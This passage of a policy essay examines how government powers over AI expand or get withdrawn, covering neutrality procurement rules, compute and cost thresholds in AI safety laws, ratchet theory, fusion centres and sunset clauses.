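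Corynne McSherry of EFF worries that "ideological content" could become code for views officials dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital-rights group, thinks an official could still use the clause to "force the hand of a vendor", but sees less opportunity for this than in the earlier drafts. Both spoke to Will (2026) for *‘Hallelujah’*.

Federal agencies can usually end a contract for their own convenience, so the power to suspend a model adds fairly little. Vague standards are a bigger problem because they let an official present a political objection as a failure of quality. Trump has already called Anthropic "woke", and officials could describe a vendor's model the same way in a future dispute. So far, there is no widely reported case of an agency using the neutrality terms against a company.

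As written, the order and the clause count legally as conditions on what the government buys. But developers usually train one model for all their customers, so if a company retrains that model to keep its federal contracts, the government has influenced what its other customers read. A court would probably look at whether the company could comply by adjusting only the government's version. OMB's guidance makes this fairly easy, because it accepts customised instructions and filters as evidence of compliance. GSA's reference to how a contractor "trains" a model is harder to confine to government users.

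### The defence of a neutrality rule

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) defends the order as protection against answers that put ideology ahead of accuracy. This is a serious argument because a chatbot that helps officials summarise public comments or explain benefits could favour one side thousands of times a day, and few users would notice. Citizens dealing with a government agency also often can't choose another provider.

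For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the political slant of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw most models as leaning left, though Republicans saw a stronger lean. Instructing a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, which suggests that vendors could often satisfy a government customer without retraining the model.

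Truth-seeking and neutrality can conflict, since a correct answer about who won the 2020 presidential election will seem partisan to some readers. The rule is easiest to defend when it requires vendors to disclose their instructions and run published tests with the political parties swapped, because outsiders can check the results. It is much harder to defend when an official can decide case by case what counts as ideological, because a later administration could keep the wording and change the targets.

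### Missouri's inquiry into a ranking of presidents

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because some chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Microsoft's chatbot had reportedly declined to rank them. Bailey suggested that the rankings might be deceptive under the state's consumer protection law, and demanded internal records about how the companies trained their systems.

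Bailey could defend the inquiry on the same ground as the federal order. Companies advertise their chatbots as helpful and objective, so a customer who pays for one has reason to complain if the company has secretly biased it. But a ranking of presidents on antisemitism is an opinion, and a state cannot prove it false as it could a claim about a car's mileage.

Missouri was using a regulatory power over what the companies told the public, not buying anything from them, so Bailey could not rely on the freedom the government has as a customer. The letters demanded records and were not a lawsuit, but a demand can itself be unlawful if an official makes it to punish speech. In May 2025 the D.C. Circuit upheld an order that stopped Texas's attorney general from demanding records from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, after finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting.

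### State laws and "truthful outputs"

In a December 2025 order on state AI laws, Trump accused states of making companies "embed ideological bias within models" (Federal Register, 2025). His example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he claimed may force models to produce false results so that protected groups do not fare worse than others.

The order required the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also required the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considers too burdensome, including any that require models "to alter their truthful outputs". States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require such alterations. The order's theory is that a company deceives its customers if it changes truthful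 answers, and federal law already prohibits deceptive business practices.

The concern has some basis, because a state that told companies which answers to give would itself be interfering with speech, and removing that requirement would leave developers freer. But Colorado's law mainly covered decisions such as hiring and lending, where a model usually predicts something rather than stating a fact. A lender that adjusts its model to treat applicants more equally may make the predictions less accurate, but it is not lying to anyone.

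An FTC policy statement also does not have the force of a statute, so courts would still have to decide whether federal law overrides a particular state law. The broadband condition is weak because conditions that Congress attaches to grants must relate to the purpose of the money, and rural internet cables have little to do with the content of AI answers. The order tries to show a connection by requiring the Commerce Department to explain how differing state laws endanger broadband projects.

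Under the same theory of deception, the FTC could also argue that a company deceives customers when it alters a truthful answer by choice, not only when a state requires it to. The commission would then be deciding which of a private chatbot's answers were truthful, possibly including answers about politics. The order does not ask for this, but a later commission could attempt it under the same law.

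## Fixed thresholds that cover more AI models over time

Officials can widen a rule by reinterpreting vague words such as "safety", but a rule with an exact number can widen without any decision, because prices or technology change while the number stays the same. Most AI safety laws apply above a fixed threshold of this kind, and American banks have worked with one for more than 50 years.

### The $10,000 cash report

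Banks in the United States must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day to the government, so that investigators can look for money laundering. The Treasury chose that figure in 1972. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Why Do 1970s Prices Dictate Anti-Money Laundering Rules?*, $10,000 was then more than a typical household earned in a year. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for Congress, calculated that the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had risen with inflation.

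Banks and other institutions filed 9 million of these reports in 1992 and more than 15 million in 2006, according to GAO's *Money Laundering* (1993) and *Bank Secrecy Act* (2008). The yearly number rose about 62 percent between fiscal 2002 and fiscal 2023. GAO says only that inflation may have contributed, and a growing economy would probably have produced more large cash payments anyway. But an inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. In 1992, an adjusted threshold would already have been above $30,000, and more than half of the reports that year were for $20,000 or less.

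The rule now covers more cases, but its purpose has stayed the same. Much of that growth has had little value, since GAO found that law enforcement used only a small portion of the reports. Bank employees still spend time on the rest, and the government ends up with records about people who did nothing suspicious.

FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, can raise the threshold by regulation, without an act of Congress. The trade association America's Credit Unions (2024) pointed this out when it asked for a $30,000 threshold, which it estimated from its members' experience would remove roughly 90 percent of the reports. FinCEN has agreed with GAO that it should reduce the number of unused reports, but the threshold has stayed at $10,000 since 1972. One likely reason is that banks pay for most of the work while the government gets the information.

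### Why AI laws count training compute

A developer can work out a model's training compute in two ways. The first, for a typical language model, is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (words or parts of words), and then by six, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The second is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reached in practice, and the length of the training run.

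Outsiders often lack these figures. In those cases Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of models, infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In mid-2025 it put OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but by May 2026 it listed the model above 10<sup>26</sup>, according to CSIS. An error of that size can lead outsiders to place a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold, although the developer would know the true figure.

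Legislators favor compute as a measure because developers can estimate how much they will use before training starts, and so can tell whether the law will apply. More compute also tends to produce a more capable model. But compute is only a rough guide to a particular model's capabilities, so defenders of the measure usually recommend it as a first filter for deciding which models need closer examination.

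President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, set the figure that most American laws have copied.

| | Threshold in operations | What applies above it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked in 2025) | 10<sup>26</sup>, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the government | Commerce Department |
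| EU AI Act | 10<sup>23</sup> for basic duties, 10<sup>25</sup> for the heaviest | Documentation, then risk assessment, incident reports and security | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup>, plus $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | Safety framework and incident reports | Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup>, plus $500 million in revenue | Safety framework and incident reports | Legislature, though the financial regulator can make rules under the act |

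### How many models pass the thresholds

CSIS found that, as of May 2026, Epoch's public data contained three models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about 15 trained with between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>. Epoch's list from mid-2025 had 33 models above 10<sup>25</sup>, but Epoch labelled ten of those estimates speculative. The CSIS count probably leaves out many uncertain cases. It probably also misses recent models whose developers published nothing about their training, since the newest of the three largest came out in July 2025. Regulators can ask developers for the real figures, so they may know of more models.

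*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will pass each threshold. Kumar and Manning projected that the total computing power used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40 percent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They divided this share among large and small models in the same proportions as between 2017 and 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90 percent of the computing power used to train released models. Kumar and Manning ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions, such as how much of the total the largest training run would use.

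The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent ranges in brackets. The first two columns count all models released by the end of the year, and the last counts only that year's new models.

| | Above 10<sup>25</sup> | Above 10<sup>26</sup> | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
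| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

A threshold that moves with the largest training run would therefore cover about 15 new models every year, while the fixed thresholds would cover a growing number each year. In 2028, about 48 new models would pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Epoch AI. A moving threshold set at a tenth of that would currently fall between the European and Californian thresholds.

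Kumar and Manning's forecast ranges contained the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, but this was an easy test because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. The three known models above 10<sup>26</sup> in May 2026 match only the bottom of their range for the end of 2025. Secrecy may explain the gap, but growth may also have been slower than they expected. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies had invested heavily in getting more out of each operation. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) also predicts rapid growth, with about 30 notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its alternative scenarios for 2027 range from about 10 to 80.

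Even the lower forecasts could strain a regulator. The people who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers were about to take effect. If a law covers more models than its regulator can examine, officials have to choose which ones to examine, and a hostile or partisan official can use that choice against a particular company.

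### A threshold in dollars

The AI Kill Switch Act would set its threshold in dollars instead of computing operations. Tom's Hardware reports that the bill would cover models trained with more than $100 million of compute at prevailing American cloud prices. Its House sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

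How many operations that buys depends on the price and speed of chips. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and reaches 40 percent of that speed in practice:

- $100 million ÷ $2 = 50 million chip-hours, or 1.8 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds
- 1.8 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 7.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

If prices then fall by 30 percent a year, the same money buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year. The compute needed to reach the threshold would pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations within a year and reach about 2.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> after three. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost $139 million at first and be covered, but the same run a year later would cost $97 million and would not be covered.

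The 30 percent figure is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen by 49 percent a year, equivalent to a 33 percent fall in the price of an operation. But rental prices also depend on demand, and a chip shortage could raise them and lower the threshold.

Over time, a model of a given size therefore becomes less likely to meet a dollar threshold. The threshold would not necessarily cover fewer models each year, though, because developers keep spending more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year and training costs grow 3.5-fold. If those trends continue, the largest training runs will exceed both compute and dollar thresholds by growing margins, but the margin will grow more slowly for dollar thresholds.

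Some bills combine a compute test with a cost test, and their coverage depends on whether a model must meet both or only one. California's vetoed SB 1047 required a model to exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations and to cost at least $100 million. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, requires only one or the other. Once 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost less than $100 million, the dollar test sets the limit under the Californian wording, so coverage grows more slowly. Under the Illinois wording, the fixed compute test sets the limit, so a model that exceeds it is covered even if it costs less than $100 million.

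### Dangerous models below the threshold

Governor Gavin Newsom had the opposite worry when he vetoed SB 1047. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

Better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations. A developer can also use distillation to build a small model from a large one, or let a model spend far more computation on each question after training. Epoch thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o4-mini, probably used fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Grok 4, by contrast, learned from more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, according to Transformer.

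Thresholds based on training computation do not count the computation used to run models, which is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Biden's order addressed one such risk by setting a lower threshold for biological models. Lowering the threshold for general-purpose models would bring in hundreds of harmless ones. A fixed threshold can therefore cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones, which is the strongest reason for giving officials some power to adjust it.

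### Who should decide which models count?

Each of the main remedies corrects one fault in a fixed threshold and leaves officials with something new to decide.

| Remedy | Fault it corrects | What officials would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing | Coverage grows as prices or technology change | Which index to use and how to measure it |
| Revenue test | Small companies face heavy duties | Which revenue counts |
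| Capability test | Small but dangerous models escape | Which abilities to test and what result is too dangerous |
| Power to update | The law becomes outdated | When to change the threshold, and in which direction |

Indexing the cash threshold would leave officials very little discretion, because government statisticians already publish a price index for other purposes. No comparable index exists for compute. If the law tied the compute threshold to the largest training run, someone would have to determine that run's size, and Epoch AI warns that its least certain estimates may be wrong by a factor of 30. A regulator could use confidential reports from companies, but then other developers couldn't check whether the law covered them. One company's enormous training run could also raise the threshold enough to exempt its rivals' models, even though those models would be as dangerous as before.

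Total revenue is harder to manipulate because companies already report it to tax authorities. According to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, the AI Kill Switch Act would count only related revenue, so officials might have to decide how much of Google's search income comes from AI. A revenue test also exempts a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing. The $500 million threshold is also fixed, so inflation and the industry's growth will bring more companies above it, much as happened with the cash reports.

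Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger itself, but they give officials more influence over the result, especially when the test is secret, as it is in the American review framework. A model also cannot be tested until its developer has at least partly trained it.

European law already lets the AI Office designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, has proposed a way to measure a model's "reach", roughly how many people it affects, as one criterion for designation. It cites biased answers as one risk that grows with reach even if the model is not especially advanced. A reach criterion makes sense for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but it would also bring ordinary models under rules written for the most capable ones, partly because of the content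 of their answers.

A power to update the threshold is the most flexible remedy, but it attracts lobbying. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed the Commission to raise the European threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Epoch estimates two models from the French company Mistral at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so even a modest increase could exempt them. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who often warns of catastrophic risk, also supported a revision, so the change could be right on safety grounds and still serve industrial policy. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to the change by April 2026.

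The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Department of Homeland Security to update the act's definitions every year. California's legislators considered a more cautious approach for SB 53. The attorney general would have reported on dangerous smaller developers, but the legislature would have had to pass a new law to cover them. CSIS calls this approach slower but more democratic.

The history of the cash threshold suggests that giving officials the power to update a threshold is not enough if they have little reason to use it. A statute could instead raise the threshold on a fixed schedule and require officials to publish their reasons for stopping an increase. If training became cheaper than legislators expected, the rising threshold could exempt dangerous models. Officials would therefore still need some power to cover a particular model below the threshold, and its developer would need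 a way to contest the decision.

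## Why some powers grow and others are cut back

The cash-report threshold came to cover more payments because nobody raised it. In most theories of how government power grows, the cause is more dramatic, usually a war or an attack. The best known is the ratchet effect, the claim that government power grows in a crisis and afterwards shrinks only part of the way back.

### Robert Higgs's ratchet

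In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the American federal government in the twentieth century, the economic historian Robert Higgs divides each episode of crisis into five stages. Government grows steadily before the crisis, expands suddenly when the crisis begins, stays large while it lasts, and then shrinks. In the last stage, steady growth resumes from a higher level than government would otherwise have reached.

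That condition is stricter than the usual summary of the ratchet. Suppose an index of government's size stands at 100, grows 2 percent a year, and would reach about 108 after four years without a war. If a war pushes it to 200 and it falls back to 108 by the fourth year, government is larger than before the war, but there has been no ratchet. If it falls only to 130 and then resumes 2 percent growth, there has been a ratchet, because government stays about 20 percent larger than it would have been without the war. Nobody can observe the 108 once the war has happened, so anyone who claims to have found a ratchet has to estimate it.

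By conventional measures, the American government was three to six times as large in the 1980s as in 1900, according to the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank that publishes the book. Higgs cares more about the scope of government's authority over economic decisions. Conscription, for example, gives government a new power, while hiring more volunteers for the army only makes government bigger.

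Even when Congress cuts a power back, it may keep a version of it long after the original emergency. A 1917 law let the president control dealings in gold and foreign exchange for the war. Franklin Roosevelt used the same law in peacetime to close the banks in March 1933. In 1977 Congress replaced its peacetime powers with a narrower law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which President Trump later used for tariffs.

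Higgs gives separate explanations for why governments expand their authority in a crisis and why they only partly give it up afterward. He argues that they expand it partly because commands hide costs that taxes would reveal. For example, a conscript who is paid less than a volunteer would demand bears part of the cost of the war, but that part doesn't appear in any budget.

Powers expanded in a crisis are not fully cut back afterwards, partly because the crisis changes what the public accepts. People who have lived under controls find that many of the predicted harms did not happen, and some now have jobs or contracts that depend on the controls. This makes them more willing to accept similar measures later, even if the original law is no longer in force.

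This claim about opinion is harder to prove than the growth. In 1918 a wartime board protected workers' right to join unions, and laws passed in 1933 and 1935 contained almost the same guarantees. The similarity suggests that legislators remembered the wartime policy, but mass unemployment could have led the public to support unions even without that policy.

### Budgets, tasks and autonomy

Other theories explain growth by incentives inside the agency and don't depend on a crisis. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen assumed that agency heads try to maximise their budgets, because larger budgets tend to bring higher salaries, more staff and more prestige. The legislature knows roughly how much a service is worth to it but not how much the service costs to provide, so the agency can ask for too much money.

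In a simple version of the model, the legislature values *Q* units of a service at *aQ* − *bQ*², and each unit costs *c*. The best output is (*a* − *c*)/2*b*, where the last unit is worth what it costs. An agency that can hide its costs can expand to (*a* − *c*)/*b*, twice the best output, where the total value only just covers the total cost. This result assumes that the legislature cannot audit the agency and would still welcome more of the service at that point. Niskanen later accepted that officials care more about the money they can spend freely than about their total budget.

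The political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed out in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agencies often refuse new work. J. Edgar Hoover long kept the FBI out of drug enforcement, partly because he feared it would corrupt his agents. Wilson concluded that agency heads value autonomy more than size. They want tasks that no rival performs and few people oppose.

Wilson also argued that when an agency's goals are vague, what its staff do each day depends heavily on their previous experience and the problems in front of them. If so, staff who are given a new power will probably come to use it for the work they were already doing.

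### Fusion centres

Fusion centres are offices in which American state and local police share intelligence with federal agencies and others. With federal support, states set up most of them in the decade after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to help detect terrorism. But in 2008 the Congressional Research Service's *Fusion Centers* reported that fewer than 15 percent of the centres interviewed still described their mission as solely counterterrorism. Slightly more than 40 percent dealt with "all crimes", and a similar share covered crimes and other hazards, such as natural disasters.

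Officials at the centres gave several reasons for widening their mission. Local police worried about gangs, drugs and street crime, and saw little point in joining an office that dealt only with terrorism. Some officials thought the whole country was moving the same way. Officials at one centre said a wider mission let it apply for more grants.

Wilson's theory fits this better than Niskanen's. Most state centres grew out of existing police intelligence units, so their staff continued to do police work, and only one centre gave money as a reason. The law did little to limit them to counterterrorism, because most centres had no statute of their own and relied on the general powers of the police agency that ran them. Widening the mission therefore usually did not require legislators to amend a statute.

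In October 2012 a Senate subcommittee published the results of a two-year investigation. It had reviewed 13 months of the centres' intelligence reports and found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped disrupt an active plot. The Department of Homeland Security could not say how much it had spent on the centres since 2003, and gave estimates ranging from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

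The full committee soon denounced its subcommittee's report and praised the centres' "significant role in many recent terrorism cases", as Dansky (2012) recounts for the American Civil Liberties Union. The centres could have helped investigators in ways that their written reports did not record, but if they often did so, the department should have been able to document it.

The criticism did not shrink the network. *Ending Fusion Center Abuses* (Brennan Center for Justice, 2022) counted 80 centres and cited a 2017 government survey in which only 16 percent of their analysts were counterterrorism specialists. It also described some centres' monitoring of lawful protest. The centre in Austin, Texas, wrote intelligence reports on candlelight vigils and a meditation circle that Black Lives Matter organisers had announced online.

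The centres' defenders now point mainly to other work. Joseph Mabin, a deputy police chief in Kansas City, described his region's centre as its main intelligence hub for the football World Cup (*Written Statement of Joseph Mabin*, 2026). Mike Sena, who heads the centres' national association, told the same congressional hearing that before the 2026 Super Bowl, analysts had supported an operation in which police arrested 29 suspected human traffickers. Another centre identified a man planning to fly a drone over the stadium, and police seized the drone.

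This work is useful, and state and local governments evidently value it, since they were paying about two thirds of the centres' costs by 2017. It is still mission creep, because the federal government justified the centres as a defence against terrorism. The case for giving local police access to federal counterterrorism data is weaker when they are looking for ordinary criminals.

### Does the ratchet have a catch?

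A mechanical ratchet has a catch that stops the wheel from turning back. In *Accommodating Emergencies*, the law professors Posner and Vermeule (2003) argue that the political version has no such catch, and that its supporters have not identified anything that lets constitutional powers grow but stops them from shrinking. The ratchet theory also assumes that people accept emergency measures without considering that they may become permanent, which is hard to believe of a public that has been through several emergencies.

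Posner and Vermeule think that long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of presidential power better than repeated emergencies do. They add that believers in the ratchet overlook opposite trends, such as the expansion of individual rights. The American Conservative, in a hostile review of their later book *Terror in the Balance*, says they hold the stronger view that checks and balances return in full after an emergency.

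Governments do hand powers back. The United States ended most wartime rationing and price controls soon after the Second World War, and Higgs's own model includes a stage of retrenchment. The dispute is over whether anything systematically prevents full retrenchment.

Some statutory powers are hard for Congress to take back because the president can veto the attempt. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let the two houses of Congress end an emergency without the president's consent. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that Congress must present all legislation to the president, who can veto it, as Pacific Legal Foundation's *Our national non-emergencies, or A Panegyric to Orwell* explains. President Trump later declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. According to the Cato Institute, majorities of 248 to 181 in the House and 53 to 36 in the Senate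 voted against him, but they fell short of the two thirds needed to override a veto.

A president can declare an emergency alone, but Congress needs a two-thirds majority to end one that the president wants to keep. A newly elected president can still end the emergency. President Biden ended the border emergency on his first day in office in 2021, although Trump declared a new one when he returned in 2025.

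Posner and Vermeule also question whether a ratchet would be bad. In *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004), they credit the Civil War with the emancipation of slaves and the Great Depression with social security, changes that politicians had struggled to make in calmer times. By the same reasoning, a power that survived an AI disaster might be one that governments should have had earlier. This is a good reason not to treat every lasting power as an abuse. It is less useful for judging repurposing, because a power can be worth keeping for its original purpose and still harm people when officials use it for another.

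Vermeule (2008) later accepted that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, and asked whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. That is the right question for judging whether the gain is excessive, but answering it requires some agreement on how much power the emergency justified.

### Evidence from many countries and states

The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney came closest to a broad test of the ratchet in *Autocratization by Decree* (2021). They compared 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a decline in democracy was 75 percent more likely under a state of emergency. This counts against the idea that emergencies are usually harmless, but it doesn't settle whether a ratchet exists, because the study covers what happens during an emergency, not which powers remain afterwards. Leaders who already intend to weaken democracy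 may also be more likely to declare emergencies.

*Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste* counts regulatory restrictions in American states during the COVID-19 pandemic. It finds that those related to the pandemic grew by 0.41 percent between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72 percent between 2020 and 2021, mostly in states that lean Democratic. The study presents this as ratcheting, but the pandemic was not over in 2021, and rising restrictions during a crisis are only the expansion stage of Higgs's model. Showing a ratchet would require another count several years later.

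In *Endogenous Ratcheting*, Novak (2025) links lasting public sector growth to institutions as well as crises. That may be a better approach than asking whether a single, general ratchet effect exists, since countries and statutes differ in how hard they make it to withdraw a power.

### Fourteen cases compared

The table applies the same four questions to the main cases. It starts with the uses that nobody has stopped.

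| Case | What was the power for? | What did officials use it for? | Did the text allow it? | What stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 213 secret searches | Criminal investigations, though promoted as counterterrorism | Mostly drug cases | Yes | Nothing |
| Fusion centres | Sharing intelligence on terrorism | All crimes, disasters and some protests | Most had no founding statute | Nothing |
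| Eurodac fingerprints | Deciding which country handles an asylum claim | Police searches | Yes, after an amendment | Nothing |
| $10,000 cash reports | Detecting money laundering | The same, but for many more payments | Yes | Nothing |
| Chip export licences | Protecting national security | Raising revenue | Doubtful | Nothing, though a tariff replaced the charge |
| Section 215 phone records | Terrorism and foreign intelligence investigations | Collecting nearly everyone's calling records | No, an appeals court held | A leak, the court and Congress |
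| Section 44 searches | Finding articles connected with terrorism | Mass searches, including of protesters | Yes, but the power breached human rights law | A European court, then ministers |
| Poole surveillance | Preventing or detecting crime | Checking a family's address for a school place | No | A tribunal |
| Landsbanki freeze | Threats to the economy, among others | Freezing a failed bank's assets | Arguably | The Treasury revoked it |
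| TraceTogether data | Contact tracing | A murder investigation | Yes, under general police powers | A new law limited it to serious crimes |
| Emergency tariffs | Responding to foreign threats | Taxing imports | No | The Supreme Court |
| AI reporting duty of 2023 | National defence | Safety reports on AI models | No court decided | A new president |
| Order on Fable and Mythos | Controlling exports | Taking two AI models away from all users | No court decided | The Commerce Department lifted it |
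| Designation of Anthropic | Keeping sabotage out of government systems | Excluding a supplier that refused contract terms | Courts disagree | A court blocked one of two designations |

Officials or courts ended or limited nine of these uses, but that does not mean that governments reverse most mission creep. The cases are known because someone leaked a document, sued, asked a question in parliament or published an audit. They leave out powers that officials have quietly misused for years and the many powers that officials have used as intended. Lawsuits also produce both the public record and the reversal, so well-documented cases make courts look more effective than they are. A fair count would have to follow every power that a legislature granted in a given year.

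### What separates the cases

Vague wording makes a power easier to expand but doesn't help it last. Officials stretched "relevant" in section 215 and "expedient" in section 44, and lost both powers. The most durable uses were those that a legislature or regulator had clearly authorised, such as secret searches in drug cases and police access to Eurodac. Courts can correct officials who go beyond a law, but they can do much less about a law that was broad from the start.

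Secrecy mainly affects how long a use lasts. The phone-records programme ran under section 215 for seven years before it was leaked, and Congress banned it within two years of the leak. Singapore's government restricted police use of tracing data within weeks of admitting to it. Yet Eurodac and the cash reports expanded in public view, so openness does not prevent expansion when few voters care about the result.

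Powers are more likely to grow when each use takes little money or time, particularly when someone else pays. Banks bear most of the cost of cash reports, and a stop under section 44 took the police a few minutes. Higgs's point about hidden costs fits both cases well, even though inflation rather than a crisis expanded cash reporting. It does not explain why Parliament repealed section 44 while the cash threshold has stayed the same for more than 50 years.

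Whether a victim could sue explains more of that difference. Jenny Paton, Kevin Gillan and Pennie Quinton each knew what officials had done to them and could take it to a court or tribunal. Before the Snowden leak, hardly anyone could prove that the government had collected their phone records. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a related surveillance programme because the challengers could not prove they had been monitored. A few months later, the leak revealed an order requiring the telephone company Verizon to hand over customers' phone records. This allowed the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, to bring the case it won in 2015.

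People rarely learn that they are in a fusion centre's files, and an asylum seeker whose fingerprints police have searched is in a poor position to sue. Even a company that can sue may prefer not to, as Nvidia did when it risked losing licences.

A change of government matters most when a power rests on an executive decision. Trump could revoke the reporting duty Biden had imposed by signing an order, whereas repealing a statute would have required a vote in Congress. Britain's new coalition ministers stopped the use of section 44 within three months of taking office, though the European judgment had already made it hard to defend.

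No single theory explains all of these cases. Higgs's ratchet fits the emergency statutes best, because they outlived the crises that produced them and later presidents found new uses for them. Wilson's theory explains the direction in which powers drifted, as when fusion centres began working on ordinary crime and police in Singapore treated tracing data like any other evidence. There is surprisingly little support here for Niskanen's theory, apart from the one fusion centre that wanted more grants. Posner and Vermeule's scepticism fits the phone records and section 44, where institutions outside the agency forced real cutbacks. None of these theories is needed to explain the cash threshold, because officials simply had little reason to act.

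### AI measures that governments withdrew

Two of the AI cases appear to be exceptions to the ratchet. A change of government ended Biden's reporting duty, and bargaining between the Commerce Department and Anthropic probably ended the export controls on Fable and Mythos. Both ended without a court ruling.

In both cases, however, the government gave up one use of a power but kept the power itself. A later president could restore the reporting duty as long as Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act, and the Commerce Department has not given up the authority it claimed in June.

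In several older cases, governments also lost or gave up one use of a power but kept others. The Treasury unfroze Landsbanki's assets but can still freeze another company's, and the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs but left sanctions under the same law in place. Counting withdrawn orders therefore exaggerates how much power governments have given up.

The export order may also have had the kind of lasting effect Higgs described. Before June 2026, few people would have expected a letter from the Commerce Department to take a chatbot offline worldwide within hours. The order has been lifted, but officials and companies still know that such a letter can do this.

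## How well sunset clauses, use limits and court review have worked

Withdrawing a single order leaves the power to issue it in place, so legislators often try to limit the power itself. They can make it expire, restrict what officials may use it for, or have someone outside the agency check each use. The United States has decades of experience with all three, much of it from surveillance.

### The argument for laws that expire

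The legal scholar Jacob Gersen made the best-known case for sunset clauses in a 2007 article, *Temporary Legislation*. Just after an attack, or when a technology is new, legislators know little about the danger or the remedy. A temporary law lets them act at once and decide again when they know more, so mistakes do less harm. It also requires supporters to win a majority to renew the law, instead of leaving opponents to win a majority for a repeal that the president can veto. This gives officials a reason to show Congress how they have used the law.

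Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar, thought ordinary majorities were too easy to find while people were frightened. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), he proposed that a president could declare an emergency alone for only a week or two. A simple majority in Congress could then continue it for two months. The next extension would need 60 percent, the one after that 70 percent, and all later ones 80 percent. A president would have to keep persuading the opposition, but once the threshold reached 80 percent, just over a fifth of legislators could end a power the country still needed. A later Congress could also repeal the rule by a simple majority if it were in an ordinary statute.

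### The PATRIOT Act's deadlines

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set an end date of 31 December 2005 for 16 of its surveillance provisions. In March 2006, after two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent. It kept end dates for the other two, section 215 and roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone to another. A third temporary power, dating from 2004, allowed surveillance of foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist group. Congress renewed all three repeatedly, including for four years in 2011, although officials said they had never used the third.

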